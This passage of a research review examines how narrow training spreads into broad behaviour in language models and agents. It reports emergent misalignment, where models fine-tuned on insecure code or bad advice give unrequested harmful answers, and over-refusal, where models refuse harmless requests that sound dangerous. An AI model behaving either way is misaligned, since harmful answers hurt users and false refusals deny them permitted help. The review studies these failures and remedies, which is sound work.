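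Models with emergent misalignment misbehave broadly, giving harmful answers that users did not ask for, though they usually still refuse openly harmful requests. This differs from a fear-like response, in which a model withholds harmless answers. Emergent misalignment is still relevant because it shows how far the effects of narrow training can reach.

The spread is also stronger for questions that resemble the training data. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on number sequences written by a language model that had been told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The models misbehaved most when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Similarly, the insecure-code models gave bad answers more often when asked to answer in Python code. Even models that had shown no emergent misalignment on plain questions showed it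 when asked for code, so a test in an unfamiliar format can miss a response that a familiar format would bring out.

### Why a general response may be easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that training on bad advice in one field can make a model behave badly in others because the general solution, "behave badly", is easier for training to reach than the narrow one, "behave badly only here". According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), this argument is based on measures of how efficient and how stable each solution was.

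Suppose the two-feature unit needs a score of 4 for the dangerous kitchen. Training could raise only the weight for the hot plate, from 0 to 4, or it could raise both weights to 2. The squares of the changes add up to 16 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the solution that spreads to other kitchens needs a smaller overall change. If the accident is the only training example, gradient descent from zero also finds this solution, because it moves both weights equally. In a model that already has an internal feature for "harmful" in general, a small change may similarly be enough to spread the response, and some researchers link this to a direction in the model's activity that represents a toxic character.

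Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning schedules (plans for raising and lowering the learning rate during training). They wanted a run that learned the financial data at least as well as another run but behaved clearly better on other questions. Apparent differences of this kind shrank towards zero as they tested more answers. In most of their experiments, the better a model had learned the narrow data, the worse it behaved on other questions. This fits the argument that the general solution is easier, but they tried only a few schedules on one combination of model and data, so a narrow solution could still exist.

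They also compared the model's internal activity on the training prompts and the test prompts. Fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike when the two had overlapped more beforehand. Activity measured before fine-tuning accounted for roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later scores between questions. Researchers might therefore be able to predict some of a response's spread before training.

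Similarity of task predicts this spread better than similarity of topic. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built a grid of prompts from three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They fine-tuned models on bad answers from one cell and tested them on every cell. The misbehaviour usually spread more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. However, it also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling a person what to do.

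To test this in a more controlled setting, Askin and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on artificial sequences. Every task had two possible answers, such as the first or the last step in a sequence. They called one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", but neither was better or more harmful. The switch to the "misaligned" answer again spread more to similar tasks than to similar topics, and it spread more widely from tasks the model had learned well. Since nothing in the data was harmful, a response can spread even when the model has no general idea of evil. This makes it more plausible that avoidance could spread in the same way, although the experiment did not test avoidance. For example, a robot that burned itself while fetching a cup might become more reluctant to fetch tools from a garage than to mop the kitchen floor.

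### How reliable is emergent misalignment?

The effect is much less universal than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and compared it with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour to some extent. The models completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would".

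Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly worse than their secure-code copies in both training runs. Three others did so in only one. The first two each have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible.

Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the well-known 20 per cent figure for GPT-4o came from eight questions that the original researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

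However, insecure code may be a relatively weak trigger. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers later produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The result of two in 12 is therefore good evidence about insecure code, but it may not hold for bad advice.

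In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the broad misbehaviour appeared late in training, when the models had nearly mastered the narrow task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93 per cent of its final skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 and still behaved no worse than the copy trained on secure code. Its behaviour deteriorated sharply after that. Seven runs of the open models produced emergent misalignment. In five of them, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. In the other two, it would have kept 75 and 87 per cent. The researchers could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, but cutting its learning rate to 3 per cent of its original value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

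Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept improving at its coding task during fine-tuning after the misbehaviour had begun to rise. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of models, since Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only in much larger ones. It may also depend on how much of the model's skill a developer is willing to lose.

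Early-stopped models may also be less safe than they appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from its secure-code copy, and this test could have missed a small difference. When they used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code copy, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Stopping early seems to have left Qwen3-235B with a tendency that ordinary questions didn't reveal.

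Other studies raise doubts about the measurements. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that differences in answer length largely explained an apparently instant recovery after retraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different automatic judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate. The usual measure also does not separate misbehaviour from a general loss of ability. The same paper calls the reason for such broad generalisation an open question.

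### False refusals as overgeneralised avoidance

A language model that refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous is the closest analogue to a robot that avoids every kitchen. Developers train models to refuse questions such as "How do I shoot someone?", and some of those models then also refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" These false refusals are a form of avoidance and an overgeneralised response to a cue. However, the training usually consists of example refusals, so the model learns from being shown what to do rather than from the bad consequences of its own answers.

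Models in recent studies still refuse harmless requests. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5 per cent of the time when given harmless requests written to resemble attempts to get around its safety training. False refusals also occur in ordinary use. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives examples such as the refusal of a harmless translation request, and its test questions include one asking for Harry Potter's social security number.

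Models can learn to refuse harmless requests even when refusals make up a small proportion of their training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes three models trained on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. The two larger models refused more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but also more than 20 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The two rates rose together during training. In the smallest model, the probability of a refusal reached about 10 per cent even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

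The researchers traced the spread of refusals to harmless requests to the heavy overlap between these requests and the harmful ones they resembled. This overlap stayed high throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning kept making the model more likely to refuse both kinds of request, and the model did not learn to tell them apart.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, varied the number and wording of refusals. They started with models that had no chat or safety training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary instructions and a set of harmful requests. In one version, the reply to every harmful request was a short refusal with no explanation, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". The table gives the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from XSTest, a standard test set, that each model answered.

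| Model | 256 safety examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 48 | 43 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31 | 28 | 24 | 20 |

Training on more refusals made all four models refuse more harmless requests, most clearly Llama, and brought little benefit. With 256 examples, Llama already answered only 2 to 3 per cent of harmful requests. Increasing the number to 2,048 reduced this to between 0 and 1 per cent, but also cut the share of harmless requests it answered by two-thirds. The smallest training set had 256 examples, so the experiment does not show what a single refusal would do to a model that had never learned to refuse.

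These figures also overstate how often the models withheld an answer. For the harmless requests, Kim and Kim counted any reply with a disclaimer or an ethical warning as a refusal, even if the model went on to answer. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 85 per cent of the XSTest requests by the same measure, so good training can evidently avoid much of the spread.

The wording of the refusals strongly affected how many harmless requests the model answered. When the refusals left out "Sorry" and gave only a reason, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal, Llama answered 71 per cent of harmless requests after 256 examples and 70 per cent after 2,048. It still answered very few harmful ones. Reasons that named the requested action raised the share of harmless requests answered to 80 per cent. The same general pattern held in models with about 70 billion parameters.

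A stock refusal is probably harmful because it gives the model an easy rule to learn. The opening words are always similar, so the model only has to learn when to produce them, and an alarming word in the request is often enough to trigger them. Kim and Kim looked at which words influenced Llama most on harmless requests. After training on refusals with reasons, an alarming word such as "kill" had the most influence in 61 per cent of the XSTest cases they inspected. After training on reasons alone, words that carried the meaning of the request had the most influence in 99 per cent. Adding the opening "Thank you for asking!" to the reasons also caused many false refusals, so a fixed opening seems to matter even when it contains no refusal.

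Kim and Kim then tied the refusal to a single word, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to conditioning a language model. They trained five versions of Llama on the same 256 harmful requests, each with its own keyword ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot"). The training replies began with a stock refusal only if the request contained that keyword, which happened in about 51 cases. The other replies gave only a reason. They then tested every version on 50 harmless requests for each word.

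The version trained to refuse at "shoot" answered 72 per cent of the harmless requests containing that word, compared with 88 per cent for a model trained only on reasons. For "steal", the figures were 52 and 64 per cent, and for "drug", 70 and 80 per cent. For "kill", the number answered was lower by only three requests out of 50. The training had therefore tied refusals to particular words, at least in some cases.

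"Money" fits this pattern less well. The version with "money" as its keyword answered 36 per cent of harmless requests about money, down from 60 per cent. But the other four versions each fell to 42 per cent on the same requests, although their training never paired a stock refusal with that word. Kim and Kim describe performance on the other keywords as comparable, but this drop looks more like a response that spread beyond its cue. Each word was tested with only 50 requests, so a larger test is needed to check this.

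Contrasting examples reduce false refusals, as the two-feature calculation would predict. *FalseReject* (2025) added harmless look-alike requests with helpful answers to the training data, and models of several sizes then answered significantly more such requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* instead trained the model, before the safety training, to produce distinct internal patterns for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. This reduced false refusals after the safety training while largely preserving the refusal of harmful requests, which is good evidence that the overlap helps to cause the spread. One of the five tests, XSTest, used the same 250 harmless prompts as this preliminary training, so the other four results are more informative.

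## Why does avoidance prevent its own correction?

If a robot has an accident in a kitchen and then turns back at every kitchen door, it gets no new evidence about what happens inside. Its estimate of the danger may stay as high as it was just after the accident, which is one way a fear-like response could survive a long period of further training.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either. They argued that ordinary learning can explain why people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change, because learners repeat actions that went well and drop those that went badly. The usual explanation for this apparent dislike is character or culture.

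A learner that underestimates an option stops choosing it, so it doesn't get the results that would correct the mistake. It can correct an overestimate because it keeps choosing the option and getting disappointing results.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1 each time it enters a kitchen. The average reward is (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = +4. Turning back always gives 0, so the robot should go in. But it keeps a running average of its results and permanently stops entering as soon as that average falls below zero. If the first loss comes on the third try, the average is (10 + 10 − 50) ÷ 3 = −10, and it stays there because the robot never enters again to get new results.

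Five wins add up to 50, which is enough to offset one loss. The robot therefore quits at its first loss only if that loss comes within the first five tries, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Later losses can also push the average below zero, which raises the chance that it ever quits to about 0.56.

A second kitchen reverses the rewards, giving −10 with probability 0.9 and +50 with probability 0.1, for an average of −4. The robot may keep going in for a while after a lucky start, but its running average of the rewards will eventually fall below zero. The robot therefore always ends up rejecting the bad kitchen, but it also rejects the good one more than half the time.

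Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a learner chooses an option less often after a bad result instead of giving it up completely. Suppose each try yields +10 or −10 with equal probability, so the true average is 0. Learners who win on the first try take nine more, and learners who lose take only one more. The later tries average out to 0 in both groups, so the winners end with an average estimate of 10 ÷ 10 = +1 and the losers with −10 ÷ 2 = −5. The average estimate across all learners is therefore −2, which is below the true average of 0.

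Better statistics would not fully solve the problem. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that most Bayesian learners, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, also underestimate the option.

There is some evidence of the effect in people. According to *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of this research, Dittmar and Duchin found that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. The theory predicts this, but those managers may also have learned something true about risk. The overview's example of trust shows the mechanism more directly. People who wrongly believe that others can't be trusted avoid them, so they never find out they were wrong.

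### Traps that come from attention

In the kitchen example, the robot quits because of bad luck. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes a similar trap that comes from paying attention to only some features of a situation. This attentional bias appeared in simulations, and an experiment with people found evidence of it. The researchers also used their models to design ways of helping people out of the trap.

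Suppose a cooker is dangerous only if its light is on and its lid is up. A robot that looks only at the light will learn to avoid every cooker with the light on, including the harmless ones with the lid down. From then on it uses only cookers with the light off, which never burn it. Its rule is wrong for cookers with the light on and the lid down, but it never uses one, so it never gets the experience that would teach it to check the lid.

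Avoidance can therefore preserve an overgeneralised response, because it removes the examples that would show which feature matters.

### Avoidance with the whole map in view

An agent can see a place without finding out what happens there. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) built a simulated agent that searches for food on a 10-by-10 grid. It can see the whole map, including all the food, but it can't see which food is poisonous. When it eats poison, or finds little or no food in a cell, it leaves a "bad memory" on the cells involved. These memories add a penalty to any later route through those cells.

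The agent plans with A*, a standard method that searches a map for the route with the lowest total penalty, rather than with a trained neural network. Only the memory penalties come from experience. The result therefore applies to a learned danger penalty in a planner and doesn't show that training a network would create the same response.

Howard gives two examples of what he calls phobic avoidance. In one, the agent takes 12 moves to reach food it could have reached in 10, and memory accounts for about 40 per cent of the cost of the route it chose. In the other, it goes to food 5 moves away when other food is 4 moves away. These detours add only one or two moves, though Howard describes such detours as long, and two examples don't show how often the problem occurs. They do show that a full map doesn't prevent avoidance when the remembered cost is used to choose the route.

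### How a policy trained by gradients gets stuck

The robot in the kitchen example quits by following a rule. A policy trained by gradients has no such rule, and it normally gives every action some chance of being chosen. It can still get stuck, because training slows down sharply for actions the agent rarely takes.

Such a policy usually gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the training step for a single decision:

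change in an action's score = learning rate × its probability × (its reward − average reward)

If the robot can only enter or turn back, and enters with probability p, the average reward depends on p as well. The slope for the "enter" score then becomes

slope = p × (1 − p) × (reward for entering − reward for turning back)

| Probability of entering | p × (1 − p) | Slowdown compared with p = 0.5 |
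|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | about 3 times |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 25 times |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | about 250 times |

Even if every kitchen is now safe, the score of a robot that enters on one visit in a thousand after its accident would therefore rise about 250 times more slowly than that of a robot that enters half the time. The factor p reflects how rarely the robot enters, since it finds the reward only when it goes in. A given rise in the score also raises the probability of entering about 250 times less at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. Together, these two effects make the probability rise about 63,000 times more slowly at first.

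A third action can make the trap worse. Mei and colleagues tested a policy that chose among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. For the robot, these might be fetching a cup from the kitchen, fetching a worse cup from the hall, and turning back. The policy initially chose the worst action with probability 0.94, the middle one with probability 0.05 and the best with probability 0.01.

The average reward at that point is 0.149, so the best action's score rises in proportion to 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085, and the middle action's in proportion to 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376, more than four times as fast. Training first moved the policy towards the middle action, which made the best one even rarer, and the policy took more than 7,000 steps to escape. When the researchers swapped the starting probabilities of the best and middle actions, the policy was close to the best one after 100 steps.

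The training program used exact gradients in both runs, so unlucky sampling did not cause the delay. Mei and colleagues also proved that training does reach the best policy in the end. After t steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in reward is at most

1 ÷ (c² × t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If c is 0.01, the formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after 100,000 steps. If c is 0.001, it takes 10 million. Training may be much faster than this limit, but *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports a proof that in some problems with many situations, the time needed can grow exponentially or faster.

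These proofs assume that the policy stores separate scores for each situation, as a table does. In a neural network, situations share weights, so training in one situation can change the response in another. This is how the game-playing agents of Lipton and colleagues forgot the edge of the hill. A robot that avoids kitchens gets no direct evidence about them, but its response to kitchens can still drift while it trains elsewhere. The drift would probably weaken its avoidance if it is rewarded for entering other rooms, and strengthen it if it also learns to turn back from them.

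### Lost exploration in language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also stop trying alternatives. Researchers track this with entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability across the options. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the formula:

entropy = −(sum over all options of probability × log probability)

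An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If one action has a probability of 0.001, the entropy is 0.008.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring. Training had rewarded successful answers, which made them more likely and left fewer attempts at anything else. The next round of rewards then narrowed the agent's choices further. *R^3* (2026) cites earlier evidence that this collapse tends to happen early in training and that performance then stops improving too soon.

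The trap can be particularly severe in GRPO, a common training method, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question 999 times in 1,000, and the training program samples eight answers at a time. About 99 per cent of groups will contain only refusals.

That calculation is an illustration, and the studies of entropy collapse did not measure refusals. The models' outputs became less varied because training rewarded success, not because of a single bad event. The studies are good evidence that training can remove the exploration a model needs, but they don't show that a model has learned to avoid something.

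Low entropy isn't always a problem either, because a model that has found the right answer should become more confident in it. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only if it continues for some time while the reward is no longer rising.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to force the agent to try the avoided action now and then. If the robot stopped entering the good kitchen after three tries with an average of −10, it would need 7.5 more tries on average to bring the average up to zero. If its program sends it in on one visit in 20, this takes about 150 visits. The same program would also keep sending it into the bad kitchen, where it would lose an average of 4 each time. If one accident could destroy the robot, a good average result would do little to justify the risk.

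Howard suggests a more careful rule for a robot that lingers at the edge of the area it knows. After a fixed time, the robot takes the safest available step into the unknown, then several more unless it detects a danger. His experiments don't test this rule. Exposure training is a more deliberate version of the same remedy.

Another remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, which encourages the agent to keep trying different actions. The bonus strengthens the push towards an action by a larger factor when the action is rarer. Suppose entering a harmless kitchen earns 1 more unit of reward than turning back. When the probability of entering is 0.001, a bonus with a weight of 0.5 makes the push towards entering about 4.5 times stronger, but the push is still about 56 times weaker than when the probability is 0.5.

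Mei and colleagues proved that this bonus makes training converge much faster, but towards a slightly wrong policy. With a weight of 0.5, the robot would eventually enter the harmless kitchen 88 per cent of the time. If entering earned a reward 1 lower than turning back, it would still enter 12 per cent of the time. A weight of 0.1 would reduce this to about once in 22,000 times. They suggest gradually reducing the bonus or turning it off after a while. They also note that the bonus encourages variety regardless of what the agent still needs to find out.

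Too large a bonus can also destabilise a language model. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), entropy collapsed under ordinary GRPO training and grew out of control when it was rewarded directly. *Long-MDR* waits until it detects a collapse, then restores an earlier copy of the model and resumes training with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. Using the stronger bonus from the start can interfere with training, because the model also needs to repeat the successful behaviour it has just discovered.

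More selective methods try to keep useful alternatives without encouraging random behaviour. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes bonuses for final answers that a model has rarely given. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proposes giving extra credit to uncertain choices in successful answers and concentrating penalties on confident choices in failed ones. A method like this might help with a confident false refusal, but only if the reward counts the refusal as a failure.

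*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) changes the gradient to give more weight to rare actions that are better than average and less to rare actions that turn out badly. From the same poor start with three actions, this method escaped much faster than ordinary training. It does this by reducing the influence of bad alternatives, which otherwise make the agent's current habit look good by comparison. A robot that can only enter or turn back has no worse third action to discount, so the strictest form of the method would hardly speed up its learning.

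Mei and Osband also found an exact counterexample in which their method gets stuck because different situations share weights. But when they tested a small neural network on images of handwritten digits, the method recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary training. This is encouraging for networks, although the bad starts did not come from a punishing event.

Optimistic starting values make an agent slower to give up on an option after bad results. If the robot starts as if it had already made five successful visits, its chance of wrongly quitting the good kitchen falls from 0.56 to 0.25, but it takes an average of 15 tries to quit the bad kitchen instead of 2.5. A single penalty of 1,000 would still cancel the effect of the optimistic start. In a network, bad results in one kitchen can also lower the optimistic values for kitchens the robot has never visited.

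An agent can also learn from others that didn't avoid the same thing. *Hot Stove Effect* explains that friends and employers expose people to activities they would otherwise avoid. Similarly, a robot that avoids kitchens might learn from records of other robots entering them safely, if its training method can use data from actions it didn't take itself.

But shared experience can have the same bias. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective hot stove effect in ratings. People try things that a group overrates and correct the rating, but fewer people try things that it underrates, so those errors tend to last. They tested their model in an online experiment and examined more than 160 million ratings from sites such as Amazon and Yelp. A fleet of robots that all received the same cautious update would have this problem, because none of them would then enter a kitchen and report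 back.

### The case for some built-in caution

Removing all caution would be a mistake, because some early accidents are too costly to recover from. The Pavlovian avoidance model gives an agent a separate fear system for this reason. One part of the agent learns which actions lead to the best overall results, counting both rewards and punishments. The fear system learns only how much punishment to expect in each place, and it pushes the agent to withdraw. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much influence the fear system has:

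tendency to act = (1 − weight) × overall value + weight × push to withdraw

In a simulated grid with painful cells and a reward at the far end, a moderate fixed fear weight of 0.5 reduced the total pain over 1,000 rounds but made the agent slower to reach the reward. At 0.9, the agent lost track of the reward and did badly on both safety and speed. In another maze, the agent could take a reward of 0.1 on one side or cross a painful patch to reach a reward of 1 on the other. The agent learned less about the larger reward when the fixed fear was stronger.

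A flexible weight worked better. It followed a running average of how surprising recent outcomes had been, so the agent was cautious at first and became bolder as outcomes became more predictable. In the grid, the agent was almost as safe as with a fixed weight of 0.5 and reached the reward much faster.

There is limited evidence that people do something similar. In a virtual-reality task, 28 people chose whether to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand back, and a wrong choice made a painful shock more likely. A model with a flexible weight fitted their choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight, but simpler measures of their behaviour showed no statistically significant effect.

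These simulations used small grids and tables of values, so they don't show that a flexible fear system would work in a large neural network. The running average could also fall because the robot stays in familiar rooms where nothing surprising happens. Its caution would then fade without new evidence about kitchens. It might go back into the harmless ones, but it would also be less careful around the stove that burned it.

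## What does a reset remove, and what does it leave?

A reset removes whatever a network stored in the replaced weights and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In many reinforcement-learning agents, it also leaves a replay buffer of old experience, and further training on that buffer can teach the network the same response again.

The household robot's makers could wipe either its weights or its buffer and keep the other. Researchers have tested resets many times, but mainly to help agents that have become bad at learning, which is a different problem from avoidance.

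### The primacy bias

Too much training on early experience can do lasting damage to an agent. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using a common algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). The training program normally updates the network once for each step the robot takes. In a version they called heavy priming, the program updated the network 100,000 times on the first 100 steps of experience, then returned to normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

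The researchers use the term primacy bias for this tendency to overfit early experience at the cost of later learning. They admit that nobody would train a practical agent so heavily on so little data, but an agent with a much lower rate of repetition, nine updates per step, also performed badly. When they gave its replay buffer to a fresh network, the new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance, which showed that the first agent had collected good enough experience but could not learn from it.

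In another task, an agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, and was rewarded only for success. It reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts but did not improve. With resets, the same algorithm found a nearly perfect policy.

The heavily primed agent may have failed both because it overfit to its first 100 steps and because its predictions of future reward grew far too large. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, 2024) traced much of the failure at high update rates to such predictions, which were inflated even for situations the agent had experienced. A simple rescaling inside the network kept agents learning at those rates without resets.

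### Resetting the weights and keeping the buffer

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset some or all of the network's layers to fresh starting weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The number of layers depended on the algorithm. For SAC, which used small networks, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps. They reset the last three of seven layers for DrQ, which learns movements from camera images, and only the last of five for SPR, which plays Atari video games.

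Resets raised the average score from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ. These averages use only the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of extreme runs. SPR's score rose from 0.38 to 0.48 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. It went up in 18 of the 26 games, more than doubling in Demon Attack, but fell in the other eight, including Pong.

The benefit depended heavily on how often the training program reused old experience. The table gives SAC's average scores at different update rates.

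| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, the agents with resets did worse, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. In a running task that ordinary SAC already handled well, resets had no major benefit and briefly lowered performance.

Agents often recovered from a reset within a few thousand steps, because they could retrain on the buffer. When the researchers also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. An ordinary penalty on large weights could not replace a reset, since none of the 11 strengths they tried overcame heavy priming.

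### Lost ability or learned avoidance?

Schulz and Scheuber class the damage in these agents as a lost ability, because the agents learned the rest of their task worse. A robot that avoids kitchens, by contrast, might learn everything else well. An early bad result can change people's choices in this narrower way. *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* (Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein, 2013) analyses an experiment in which 200 students repeatedly chose between a safe button with a fixed payment and a risky one that paid either more or less. Students whose first risky choice paid the lower amount went on to choose the risky button 31 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those whose first risky choice paid the higher amount. The difference was still measurable on the hundredth trial.

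Losing this ability is called loss of plasticity. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025), in *AltNet*, say that a network has lost plasticity if more training improves it less effectively than it would improve a fresh network. They treat the primacy bias as one form of this loss. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare and colleagues, 2024), a prominent study of the problem, tested networks that had to learn one task after another. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), standard networks lost all their plasticity within a few million gradient steps.

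One suspected cause is a build-up of dormant units, which output almost nothing for nearly every input. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, count a unit as dormant if its average output is less than a tenth of the average for its layer. In a layer that averages 2.0, a unit averaging 0.1 is dormant because its ratio is 0.05. A dead ReLU is the extreme case. They also count units that are active for more than 90 per cent of inputs. A ReLU that is nearly always active passes its input along unchanged, so it adds little to what the network can represent.

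Growing weights are another suspect. In some networks, larger weights produce proportionally smaller gradients, and *SingularClip* (2026) therefore defines

effective learning rate = learning rate ÷ overall size of the weights

If the weights grow tenfold during training, the effective learning rate falls to a tenth, and learning can eventually stall. Researchers also track the effective rank of a layer, which is roughly the number of independent patterns its units can produce. Ten units that always rise and fall together add about as much to the effective rank as one unit.

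These measures do not always agree. In *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), effective rank differed between training methods on a long series of image tasks, but the size of the weights differed mainly between the two network designs. Maheshwari and colleagues say the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown and cite earlier work that found counterexamples to every proposed measure. Combinations of remedies tend to work best, which *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) takes as a sign of several mechanisms. Plasticity loss may also be smaller outside the laboratory. Most experiments switch tasks abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less loss when the change was gradual.

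None of these measures would detect a fear of kitchens, because a robot could have no dormant units and still turn back at every kitchen door. Nikishin and colleagues ran a better test, in which a fresh network trains on the old agent's buffer. If the fresh network does well, the fault was in the old weights. If it learns to avoid kitchens too, the buffer contains enough to recreate the avoidance. The same robot could have both problems, and a network that had lost plasticity would learn little even from a hundred records of safe kitchens.

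### What newer work has found

Later studies support the value of resets but also show more of their costs. One problem is that old records keep their influence. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, worked out how often a training program reuses each record if it draws from the buffer at random. Their program made ten updates per step with 256 records each, or 2,560 draws. When the buffer holds k records, each one therefore comes up 2,560 ÷ k times per step on average. Adding this up over training gives

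expected number of draws ≈ 2,560 × ln(final number of records ÷ position of the record)

In a buffer that grows to a million records, the 1,000th comes up about 17,700 times and the 500,000th about 1,800 times. Kang and colleagues point out that resets do not change these totals, but the totals overstate the imbalance for a reset network, because its new weights never trained on the earlier draws. After a full reset at step 500,000, the new weights would train on each of those two records about 1,800 times by the end, and on the 900,000th only about 270 times. They would replay an early burn about as often as any other record from before the reset, but still more often than recent records.

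In a test on two movement tasks, agents with repeated resets still fitted their newer experience poorly. When Kang and colleagues made the program draw old records less often and added new layers to the network during training, final scores were 53 and 27 per cent higher than with resets alone. They call this test "not exhaustive", but their full method also did well across 41 tasks.

Drawing old records less often would not erase the burn. In the two-task test, every record was always at least a tenth as likely to be drawn as the newest one.

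In a buffer of a million records, the record of the burn would still be drawn about as often as under random sampling, while each of the newest records would be drawn about nine times as often. Newer records would correct the robot's avoidance only if some of them came from kitchens. Favouring surprising records might not work either, since *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) notes that this method can also suffer from the primacy bias.

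Performance also drops after each reset. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by using two networks. One acts while the other, freshly reset, trains on experience from a shared buffer, and the two swap roles at fixed intervals. Averaged over training, this method scored about 12 per cent higher than ordinary full resets and 38 per cent higher than no resets. Performance fell when the researchers cut the buffer from a million records to 400,000, which confirms how much a reset agent depends on its old experience.

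Resets can also damage what an agent has learned. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found that their effect varied between environments, and suggests that they can cause irreversible losses by disrupting useful structure. McCutcheon and colleagues therefore use partial resets, which move each unit's incoming weights only part of the way back:

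new weight = (1 − r) × old weight + r × fresh starting value

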